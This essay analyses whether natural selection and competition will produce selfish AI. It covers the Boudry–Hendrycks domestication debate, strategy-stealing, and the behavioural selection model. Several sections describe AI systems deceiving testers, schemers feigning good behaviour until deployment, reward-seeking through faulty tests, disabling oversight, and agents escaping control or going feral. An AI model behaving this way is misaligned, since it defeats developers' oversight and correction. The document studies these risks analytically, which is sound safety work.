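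One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to write new versions of coding agents and then tests whether they are better. Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. He contrasts the Darwin Gödel Machine with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, and so did parasites of those parasites, although nobody selected for either.

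Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall control when anyone can download, copy and modify a model. Boudry replies that farming normally had nobody in overall control either. Thousands of medieval breeders made separate and often unconscious decisions, and such variety should make it less likely that every lineage converges on one selfish type.

Boudry gives a similar answer to the worry that online platforms may select AI for engagement or for evading filters, and that attackers may select it for offensive capability. He says these are human breeders with bad aims, much like tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive. That is true, but it considerably weakens his reassurance, which depended on people selecting for obedience and cooperation. If some people select for evasion instead, systems that evade control can spread while remaining fully domesticated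 in his sense.

On intelligence, Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers now select agents for their ability to write code and use other computers.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues argue that when the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcome in that range. Boudry objects in his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, that such precaution does not account for the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more burning of fossil fuels and, by his account, tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution.

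But Boudry is open to a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the disagreement about principle, and it is mostly about urgency.

### Selecting for the appearance of docility

The best point in the reply from Müller and colleagues is that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour. Boudry answers that dog breeders could see only outward behaviour too. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what the people selecting it are looking for and act accordingly.

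Boudry and Friederich say that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so using deception to explain how it became selfish threatens to be circular. They add that for natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to correct it.

The circularity is not a serious problem. Selection can start from a few deceptive systems, however they arose, and imitation of human writing could produce them. The requirement that correction fail for many generations is harder to meet, and a simple model shows how much correction would be enough.

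Suppose that undetected deceptive systems leave $1+s$ times as many successors as honest ones. In each generation developers catch a fraction $d$ of the deceptive systems and make no successors from them. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then changes each generation by a factor of

$$(1+s)(1-d),$$

and deception declines whenever $d > s/(1+s)$. If deception brings a 10% advantage, developers need to catch only a little over 9% of deceptive systems per generation. Domestication can therefore work with very imperfect detection, which counts against the demand by Müller and colleagues for absolute control.

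If developers catch only 5% of deceptive systems, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by 4.5% per generation, and deceptive systems go from 1% of the population to half of it in about 105 generations. That takes about a century with one model release a year, or about two years with weekly revisions of an agent's prompt.

The catch rate probably won't stay fixed, though, because testing leaves behind the deceivers that are hardest to detect. Developers can also improve their detection methods, so whether the rate rises or falls depends on whether detection or deception improves faster.

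Boudry also doubts that current language models deceive in the evolutionary sense. He says deception requires a stake in the outcome, which a moth's genes have because moths with misleading wing patterns leave more offspring. He writes that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This conflicts with Boudry's earlier essay, where he says that deception seems to lower a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If detected deception can leave a model with fewer successors, undetected deception can presumably leave it with more.

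### Whether competition changes the breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results no company intended, but they point to two industries where it didn't erode safety. Airlines publish their safety records and compete on them. Pan Am's security failures, revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower its standards.

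In both industries, regulators could focus on fairly specific failures, such as a reactor losing its coolant. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more possible uses and ways to fail, and that engineers understand less about how it works. They see no reason why either difference would favour selfish systems.

Both differences could still affect which developers succeed. Suppose two developers start at the same size. One rejects every model that misleads its testers and grows by 5% a year, while the other accepts some of these models and grows by 15%. After ten years the careful developer's share falls from half to about 29%, although neither has changed its standards. If customers can see the difference and prefer the careful developer, it may well be the one that grows faster. So even if every developer selects deliberately, competition between them can change what the industry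 as a whole selects for.

Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on alignment tests and that competition has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is encouraging evidence that commercial pressure does not always reduce safety. But alignment tests, too, measure only outward behaviour.

### Human control in late 2026

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind said about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly.

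A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He called it a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu said humans would keep oversight and didn't claim the process runs by itself.

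These figures measure who does the work of development, but domestication depends on who decides which systems have successors. Nothing in the figures suggests that an AI system makes those decisions at Google, so Google's models are still domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. But AI systems that help design and train their successors also influence which candidates people get to choose from. This could weaken human control considerably, even if people still approve every release.

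A reader of Boudry's rejoinder argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral had already collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. By the definition it hadn't, since agents can escape a restriction without gaining control over which models people train next. But the definition is a little too coarse here, because agents might reproduce in ways other than training a new model.

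Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties:

- whether an agent can create new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories or code persist in those instances
- whether the system can vary them
- whether something rewards some variants over others
- whether the agent has access to outside resources such as cloud computers

An agent with all five could start a lineage even while its developer controlled every training run. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts and memories as well as models, which would at least make such a lineage easier to notice.

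### How long domestication can last

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems competed and reproduced without human supervision for many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone deliberately releases it.

Boudry expects an arms race to follow, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones, much as defenders have contained computer viruses for decades without eliminating them. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, though he acknowledges that humans wiped out several large animal species. His prediction about the end state relies on biological analogy about as much as Hendrycks's does.

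The domestication argument is therefore also a claim about which kind of selection will last. It needs an account of how people keep control from one generation to the next as AI does more of the work. Boudry and Friederich mostly offer a trend. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, people direct ever more of the evolution of other species, and greater intelligence should further reduce the role of blind selection. They add that superintelligent AI systems would design their successors deliberately. That may be true, but selection could then remain deliberate long after people had lost control of it.

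Small annual risks also add up. If the chance of a release that nobody can contain is 1% a year, the chance of at least one within fifty years is about 39%. The domestication argument is reassuring over that period only if there is reason to think the annual risk is much smaller or will fall.

Breeding might still affect how AI systems behave after they escape human control. One reader of Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs remain much friendlier to people than wolves are, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI systems would likewise start with the dispositions developers had given them, and how long these lasted would depend on how quickly the systems changed once they were reproducing on their own.

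## The case that competition selects conduct and leaves values open

How long an AI system's dispositions last under competition depends partly on how they affect its behavior, because customers, rivals and training algorithms respond to what the system does and have no direct access to what it ultimately wants. If agents with quite different aims would all do the same things to win, competition gives none of those aims an advantage.

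A system that wants to cure diseases also has reason to gather resources and copy itself, since it can then cure more diseases. If it is patient, it can act exactly like a pure self-propagator while the competition lasts and work on curing diseases afterwards. This argument directly answers Hendrycks's claim that pure self-propagators would win in the end.

The argument holds only if both terms of the Price equation are zero. The selection term is zero if caring about people makes no difference to conduct during the competition, because caring then doesn't affect how many successors a system leaves. The second term is zero if values are copied faithfully to those successors. Otherwise, values will drift even without selection.

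### Racing first and spending later

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early version of the argument in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then begin building happy societies.

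The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry an instruction to do this. But any interstellar probe needs an AI system and a huge store of technical data, so the instruction might add only one part in a billion to its stored data. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the probe might travel one part in a trillion slower. When the Locusts had gone ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

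Shulman's argument also requires the race to end. If free resources never ran out, the same handicap would grow to a trillion light-years after a trillion trillion light-years of travel, and the Locusts would take nearly everything. He replies that the expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach, so selection stops before such tiny differences matter.

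Shulman also assumes that error-correcting codes would keep the probes' goals intact, which seems reasonable for stored data but less certain for a mind that learns on the way. He further assumes that settlers can hold what they take. A reader objected that if settlers had to use all their resources for defence, nothing would be left for happiness. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are large, and that settlers could at least use their resources quickly.

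### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applies similar reasoning to competition between people and unaligned AI, which pursues aims people didn't intend. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, like money, is useful for many different goals.

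Suppose people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy. On average each group should do as well as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the future. They could do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

The people in this example have capable AI systems that work for them, so alignment is still necessary under the assumption. The assumption also only preserves starting shares, so if unaligned systems already control half of everything, people can expect to keep only the other half.

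Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised several objections in discussion with Christiano, including that most people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might, and so would invest less in it. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that even this could deprive people of much of the potential value of the universe.

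Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, because AI systems that defer to their short-term preferences will also defer to their mistakes. Christiano answered that he had in mind preferences such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and that the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources were useful. It seemed to Dai that Christiano was interpreting "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

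Christiano himself added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This failure is probably the most likely to occur soon, because it doesn't require the AI to have a better strategy. Kulveit and colleagues describe scenarios in which companies and governments give up control in much this way.

### Values that are costly to hold

In a talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete even if researchers solve technical alignment. He expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive, but says this doesn't mean human values will. A parent who hires a security guard contributes no labour, yet the guard's work still serves the parent's values. Highly competitive AI systems could serve human values in the same way.

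Carlsmith then separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement would help both. A "locust-like" agent wants only to grow and consume, so no such agreement with it is possible. An AI that wants paperclips would agree not to burn galaxies for a little extra speed because it wants to turn them into paperclips, while a locust has no other use for them.

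If burning a galaxy made the next journey 1% faster, locusts would gain about 100 million light-years over a ten-billion-light-year race, compared with the hundredth of a light-year in Shulman's example. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources whenever the extra speed left them with more in the end, and would stop as the accessible universe filled up. That may well keep them competitive, but good values can survive the race and still lose much of what they were meant to achieve, because fewer resources would be left to support happy people.

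This matters less if whoever reaches a resource first can easily defend it. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance of that, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. The estimate rests on guesses about space warfare, and others pressed the commenter for reasons.

Carlsmith lists several other costs that good values might carry, and most don't depend on space travel:

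- Refusing to lie or steal limits an agent's options, as Hendrycks also argues.
- The most competitive strategy might itself involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss.
- An agent that cares about biological humans has to protect them, and they are fragile.
- An agent that doesn't mind if its values change can save the expense of keeping them stable.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
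- An agent that stops to reflect may lose to one that doesn't. Commenters gave the example of a race to launch the first space probes.

The resources needed to protect people could vary enormously. An AI that gave people one millionth of its concern could probably spare them in calm conditions. If competing AI economies heated the Earth until people could live only in vast shelters, one millionth might not be enough.

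Carlsmith admits that his locust example is slightly unfair, because he can choose whichever rival has the advantage, and real competition may never produce that rival. Still, he thinks the best futures would need substantial limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents. Such limits also frighten him, because a power strong enough to enforce them could become tyrannical or stop all further growth and discovery.

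### Whether competition goes on shaping values

Patience does little for an agent if its successors want something else. People who expect competition to go on shaping values argue that this favors agents that don't much care what their successors want. An agent with a specific aim must check each successor, and may hesitate to copy itself widely or adopt a powerful design that it can't verify. An agent content with any powerful successor can skip these checks. Similarly, countries have often lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very influential, and in that sense so did their founders.

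The usual reply is that AI systems can copy themselves exactly and perhaps read one another's minds, so their values should be far more stable than ours. But they can also redesign themselves far more radically than people can, which leaves more to check. This objection applies more widely than Carlsmith's locusts, since it holds for an AI that wants paperclips as much as for one that wants people to flourish.

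An agent can succeed because it values growth for its own sake, or because it sees that growth serves whatever else it values. If early AI systems are short-sighted, as people often are, they won't pursue growth for the second reason, so selection will act directly on their values. The more generations pass before patient systems appear, the less of any initial concern for people is likely to remain.

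Beren Millidge argues in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that selection on human conduct did shape human values. A group that cooperates can defeat people who act alone, so competition favoured affection, which makes people help each other, and anger, which makes them punish cheats. People can't work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them, so they follow a rule against it and come to value the rule.

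An agent with enough computing power could calculate exactly when to cheat and would not need such rules. It might still cooperate, perhaps always, but without having values in the sense moral philosophers mean. So the separation of conduct from values seems more plausible for agents with great foresight than for agents that have to rely on habits.

Millidge thinks that competition among many AI systems could produce recognisable values again, but only if the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and a memory of who cheated. Large gaps in power would weaken cooperation, though an agent stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together. Hendrycks argues that such cooperation could still leave people out.

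### Different motives, same behaviour in training

The separation of conduct from values also appears within a single training run, where it is much less comforting. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* which "cognitive patterns" training will strengthen. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and some act like motives. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns led to rewarded actions.

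Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model that judges its work. A pattern that leads to higher reward gains influence over the system the developer eventually deploys. To estimate a motive's fitness, one asks what an agent with that motive would do, then how much those actions would increase the motive's influence after deployment.

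In the simplest version of the model, three kinds of motive can do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and seeks reward because it has to be deployed first.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, that together earn the highest reward.

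If one of the tests is wrong, all three write code that passes it anyway. A model that wants to do what its developers intended may write correct code and fail the test. Here, training can't separate the three motives, but it favours all of them over the intended one. Developers can reduce this pressure by correcting the tests, or by telling the model during training that passing faulty tests is acceptable.

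Like Shulman's Eudaimonians in space, the schemer in training copies the winning conduct and saves its own aims for later. If good values can survive competition this way, bad values can survive training the same way. After deployment, different motives lead to different behaviour. In the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen expects an AI that seeks long-run power to do things like disable oversight, but thinks an AI with a kludge of motives tuned to training is unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently.

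Which motive emerges then depends on considerations other than reward, and these conflict. Schemers are more likely because any of many possible long-term goals could produce one. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to the reward each time, which is slower than wanting the reward directly. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Mallen works, cites this speed advantage and the simplicity of the goal as the reason to take reward-seeking seriously. A schemer that only pursues reward throughout training might also lose its original goal through disuse. Nobody knows how much weight each of these considerations deserves.

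Selection in training is also far from complete. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without learning exploits that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays fairly close to what they learned earlier from human text, so intended motives may survive even when other motives would earn more reward.

Developers add another round of selection when they test a model before release. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, and they give the reward if the model does it. A pure reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself. A schemer that wants to be deployed has reason to refuse, so the test can remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. But schemers may also get caught, either by mistaking a test for a real opportunity or by taking risks for their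 long-term goal.

The model treats a motive's fitness as fixed by the structure of training, and this may be wrong. If developers catch and penalise a crude exploit early on, a model may never try the subtle version that would have been rewarded, so early events can determine which motives form. Mallen also says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AI systems want. Values that selection left alone can still change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says that selfish, unambitious motives could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment, for instance as copies of a model influence one another through shared context.

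### What patience requires

Shulman and Christiano use one limit argument to counter another. Patient agents do as well as ruthless ones only if they survive long enough to benefit from waiting and their small early losses stay small.

Suppose two groups start with equal resources and both grow by 10% per period, but one also gives up 1% of its resources every period for the sake of its values. After 100 periods it has about 37% as much as its rival, or 27% of the total. After 500 periods it has less than 1% of the total. If it gives up the 1% only once, at the start, its share falls to 49.7% and stays there.

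Patience helps with spending that can wait, such as building happy societies, but not with checking successors, refusing to deceive or keeping people alive, because an agent has to do those things while it is still competing. If they use even 1% of its resources per period, agents with the good values in this example end up with almost nothing.

A single early loss can also be harmful. Suppose one loss leaves a group slightly smaller, which reduces its growth from 10% to 9%. After 100 periods its share is about 28%, almost as bad as if it had taken the loss every time. But if each group grows only until it fills its own territory, the smaller group fills its half about a tenth of a period late and loses nothing permanently. Shulman's finite universe resembles this last case only if settlers can defend what they reach.

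Survival sets a further limit. Let $g$ be an agent's growth per period and $h$ the chance that something destroys it or changes its aims in that period. Waiting one more period increases the resources it can expect to spend on its present aims only if

$$(1+g)(1-h) > 1 .$$

With 10% growth per period, waiting is better on average only if $h$, the chance per period that an agent fails to survive with its aims intact, is below about 9%. Even if $h$ is 2%, only about 13% of agents that wait last 100 periods with their aims intact.

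If developers expect to retrain or replace an AI model within months, $h$ is close to 1 unless the model's successor inherits its aims. A schemer in that position has little reason to wait. It may act early, while it is still weak and easier to catch, or it may never find an opportunity.

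## The case against reasoning from end states

Whether patience is an advantage depends on growth rates, losses and chances of survival, and a verbal argument about competition can leave all of these out. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint about Hendrycks's paper. Evolutionary biology and economics use many formal models, so Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not presented one.

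Cowen wanted any such model to include two features. First, people will, at least in the early days, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and Cowen doubts that most people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can offer AIs contracts of the kind economists study in principal-agent theory, where a principal hires an agent whose effort is hard to observe.

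Suppose a job brings in 100 on average if the agent takes care and 60 if it doesn't, and taking care costs the agent 10. If the principal sells the job to the agent for a fixed price of 80, the agent makes 10 by taking care and loses 20 by being careless. An agent indifferent to risk will then take care even if nobody watches. One that dislikes risk will want some guaranteed pay, which weakens its reason to work hard. Cowen expects such an agent would still do a fair amount of work in many cases. If it did none, people might stop investing in it, and selection would remove it.

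Both features make useful AI more likely, but neither is enough to make it safe. Systems may please people by flattering them, as in Harris's example. The contract works only if the principal can withhold something the agent wants and the agent can't simply take it. Cowen himself expects both features to last only for a while.

Cowen also describes what risk-averse AIs would do "in the final equilibrium", so a model with his two features could still be an argument from an end state. Many game theorists hold the position stated in *Basins of Attraction*, that showing an equilibrium exists doesn't make it a plausible outcome, and that one must also describe a process by which players can reach it. Nash proposed such a process in his thesis. According to *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025), Papadimitriou and Piliouras go further and hold that game theory should study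 whatever outcomes learning produces, even where learning never converges to a Nash equilibrium.

### Does competition leave only firms that maximise profit?

Economists have argued for decades about a claim very like Hendrycks's. In 1953 Milton Friedman appealed to natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that managers need not calculate anything, because firms that happen to act as profit maximisers would prosper and grow, while the rest would lose resources. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

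Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made the more modest claim that a firm survives if it makes some profit. This requires only that it do better than its actual competitors, so the surviving firms may all be far from maximizing profit.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road, although none of them knew about the petrol. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any driver changing course. In the same way, an economist can predict that higher wages will favour firms that use less labour, even if no manager responds to wages. The economist can predict this direction of change without knowing where the change will end.

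Luck can also look like fitness. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about ten. Someone who met only those players might well credit them with a winning strategy.

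Trial and error also doesn't have to lead to the best behaviour. Alchian compared it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last change was an improvement. How common a behaviour becomes also depends on how often firms try it, and Alchian saw no good reason to assume that they try the most viable behaviours most often.

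Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) challenged Friedman directly. According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter tried to identify the conditions under which selection could favour maximisers. Inheritance is an obvious condition, because if the firm that makes the best choice this year is no more likely than others to make the best choice next year, its growth does not spread good choices.

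### Why profit maximisers eventually fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached almost the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm holds a reserve of capital, earns or loses a random amount each period, and goes bankrupt if the reserve runs out. The owner decides how much to pay out. Profit is the expected value of the payouts, with later ones discounted.

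Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so above some level $b^*$ a dollar is worth more to investors if the firm pays it out. An owner who maximises profit therefore never lets the firm's capital grow past $b^*$. With capital capped at that level, a long enough run of bad luck will bankrupt the firm, and given unlimited time, such a run is almost certain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a small fixed payout a firm adds 1 million to its reserve in a good year and loses 1 million in a bad one, and that 60% of years are good. If the owner starts with 5 million and pays out anything above that, five bad years in a row would bankrupt the firm. The chance of that in any given five years is about 1%, and on average the firm lasts 74 years. If the owner starts with the same 5 million but lets the reserve grow, the firm has an 87% chance of never failing, because after a few good decades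 it can absorb almost any run of losses.

Investors may still fund the second owner. Suppose they can get 8% elsewhere and this firm is capable of returning 12%. The owner can pay them 8% and put the rest into the reserve. Only the weakest firms that still attract funding have to maximise profit. New maximisers may keep entering the market and failing, while the number of firms that never fail grows. After a long time, nearly all existing firms are ones that didn't maximise profit.

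This is itself a limit argument and has the usual weaknesses. If the first owner starts with 20 million and pays out only what exceeds that, the firm is still certain to fail eventually, but it lasts about 50,000 years on average, so its failure no longer matters to anyone.

The result also concerns the number of firms rather than their wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which cautious firms come to dominate the population while a few profit maximisers hold most of the money. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI, since a few power-seeking systems with most of the computing resources would be more dangerous than many with very little.

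Friedman's conclusion does survive in one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no investor then has a reason to fund anything else. Dutta and Radner find that even a short delay in copying lets other firms back in.

AI is probably closer to this exception than most industries are. A developer can start another copy of a model very quickly, although chip supply limits the number of copies, and rivals usually can't get a closed model's parameters. So easy copying gives some support to Hendrycks's style of argument, at least for competition among copies that one developer runs.

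Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* gives another reason to doubt Friedman. It shows that a firm with market power can benefit from spite. Suppose two firms each make 10, and one spends 2 on a tactic that costs the other 5. The spiteful firm makes 8 and its rival makes 5. If survival depends on making more than the rival, the spiteful firm is more likely to survive than before, although it makes less money. Competition can therefore lead to a worse end state than the one predicted.

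### When accurate traders survive

In another version of the market selection hypothesis, traders who judge the future accurately should win money from traders who don't, until accurate traders own nearly everything. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that whether this happens depends on what people can trade.

In a complete market, where traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, which traders survive depends entirely on their beliefs and patience. All else equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and who didn't rule out the truth at the start.

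Suppose two equally rich traders bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each saves a fixed fraction of their wealth in every round and divides it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. One correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, and the other believes it is 50%. Each heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and each tails multiplies it by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the accurate trader is about 7.5 times as rich as the other.

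Now suppose the accurate trader saves only 96% of their wealth each round and the other saves 99%. After the same 100 tosses, the accurate trader has about 26% of the combined wealth, and that share will keep falling towards zero. Their better judgement doesn't make up for their higher spending. Similarly, Shulman's Eudaimonians could keep up with the Locusts only by putting off their spending.

Blume and Easley show that accurate traders may lose in an incomplete market, where traders can't bet on everything they disagree about. For example, if the only investment is a share in one company, a trader who is too optimistic about it may save more than a realist does and grow richer as a result. Coury later found that incomplete markets let a range of beliefs survive, some of which never converge to the truth, however patient the traders are.

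So even the claim that competition rewards accuracy, which sounds almost self-evident, depends on assumptions about saving and about what people can trade. The claim that competition rewards deception in AI presumably depends on at least as many.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Biologists have had a similar dispute about honesty. Huttegger and Zollman (2013), in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, say that a biologist who finds a puzzling behaviour has to explain both why it persists and how it arose. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) can explain why it persists, but they argue that biologists have often treated it as explaining both.

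Their main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised in 1991. He named it after a soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man. In the game, a child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can beg, which lowers its chance of survival, or stay silent. The parent then decides whether to give it some food.

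*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman 2015) models a child who can beg a parent for food. Without the food, a needy child loses $a$ and a healthy child loses a smaller amount $b$. The child loses $c$ by begging, and the parent loses $d$ by giving the food. Because the parent and child are related, each also counts the other's success, weighted by $k$.

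Take $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$, $d = 0.2$ and $k = 0.5$. The parent wants to feed a needy child, since half of 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not a healthy one, since half of 0.3 is less than 0.2. A healthy child still wants the food, because it gains 0.3 and counts half of its parent's loss of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If begging did a child no harm, healthy children would beg too, and the parent could learn nothing from it.

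A costly signal solves this. Honest begging is an equilibrium when

$$b \le c + kd \le a ,$$

which here means a begging cost between 0.2 and 0.7. A healthy child then has nothing to gain by begging, while a needy child does. When the cost lies strictly within this range, honest begging is the game's only ESS. Biologists took this as support for the handicap principle, which holds that signals must be costly to be honest.

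But the game has other equilibria in which no child begs and the parent ignores begging. If half of all children are needy, a parent that knows nothing about its own child does best to feed it. Suppose begging lowers the child's own success by 0.25, and parent and child each count the other's success at half weight. Both then do better without begging than with honest begging. The child gets 1.4 instead of 1.175, and the parent gets 1.3 instead of about 1.26.

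The silent arrangement isn't an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Since no child begs, a parent that would respond differently to begging does exactly as well as the others, so selection doesn't remove it. Someone who looks only for an ESS will therefore miss an outcome that populations often end up in.

Huttegger and Zollman used the replicator dynamics to simulate populations from random starting points. In some versions of the game, fewer than 20% reached honest begging, even though it was the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Kane and Zollman then generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest begging was an equilibrium, and ran each from 1,000 random starting points. In almost half of the games, the basin of attraction for honest begging was extremely small.

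The burden that makes begging honest also makes honest begging hard to get started. A child that begs before many parents respond bears the burden and gets nothing, and a parent gains little by responding before most beggars are needy. Kane and Zollman found that a lighter burden generally made honest begging easier to reach. But if the burden becomes too light, healthy children start to beg as well.

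With these less burdensome signals, the population can end up partly honest. Needy children always beg, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents respond only some of the time. If more healthy children begin to beg, parents respond less often, so begging becomes less worthwhile and fewer healthy children do it. Kane and Zollman found that populations reached this mixture far more often than full honesty, including when more burdensome signals were also available. A stable mixture of honest and deceptive behaviour may therefore be likelier than either extreme, at least in this game.

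The percentages depend on the starting points, which were random in the simulations. Real populations don't start at random, and a species whose ancestors already begged a little might reach honest begging easily. Still, the simulations show that a state isn't necessarily likely to evolve just because it is the only ESS.

A different process can also give a different result. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had reinforcement-learning agents play the game, and most didn't learn honest signalling. They usually settled on silence, with the donor either always giving or always keeping the resource, depending on the payoffs. This evidence is limited because the results cover cases where the recipient is always in need or never in need, so a signal would carry no information.

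Even agents with identical interests can fail to communicate perfectly. Huttegger and Zollman consider a game in which a sender sees the state of the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. Every ESS has perfect communication, and two biologists had written that honest signalling "would be expected" in such cases. With two equally likely states, nearly every starting point leads to perfect communication. With three, about 5% of starting points lead to partial communication. The ESS therefore predicts behaviour well in this version of the game but poorly in the Sidney game, and the two cases can't be told apart from the definition of an ESS.

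### What equilibrium analysis does well

Equilibrium analysis needs fewer assumptions than a model of the whole process. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) explains that static stability depends only on players' incentives to change strategy, and requires no assumption about how they respond to those incentives. This is an advantage for AI, because nobody knows how much future change will come from imitation, retraining or investment, and a forecast that depends on the exact mix could be precise but useless.

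Equilibrium analysis also identifies states that can last. Under the replicator dynamics, a population close to an ESS moves back towards it. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund call the close connection between such processes and Nash equilibrium the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. One part is that if a population starts with every strategy present and converges under the replicator dynamics, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium analysis can therefore rule out many end states without a simulation.

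Models of the process also have a weakness, since a modeller can often get a different answer by changing the details. In the signalling game with shared interests, adding mutation can make perfect communication certain, but only in some amounts. If agents interact only with their neighbours, two incompatible signalling systems can persist side by side. Someone who wanted honesty or deception to win could probably find a process that gives that result. Equilibrium analysis is harder to adjust, although the modeller still has to choose the payoffs.

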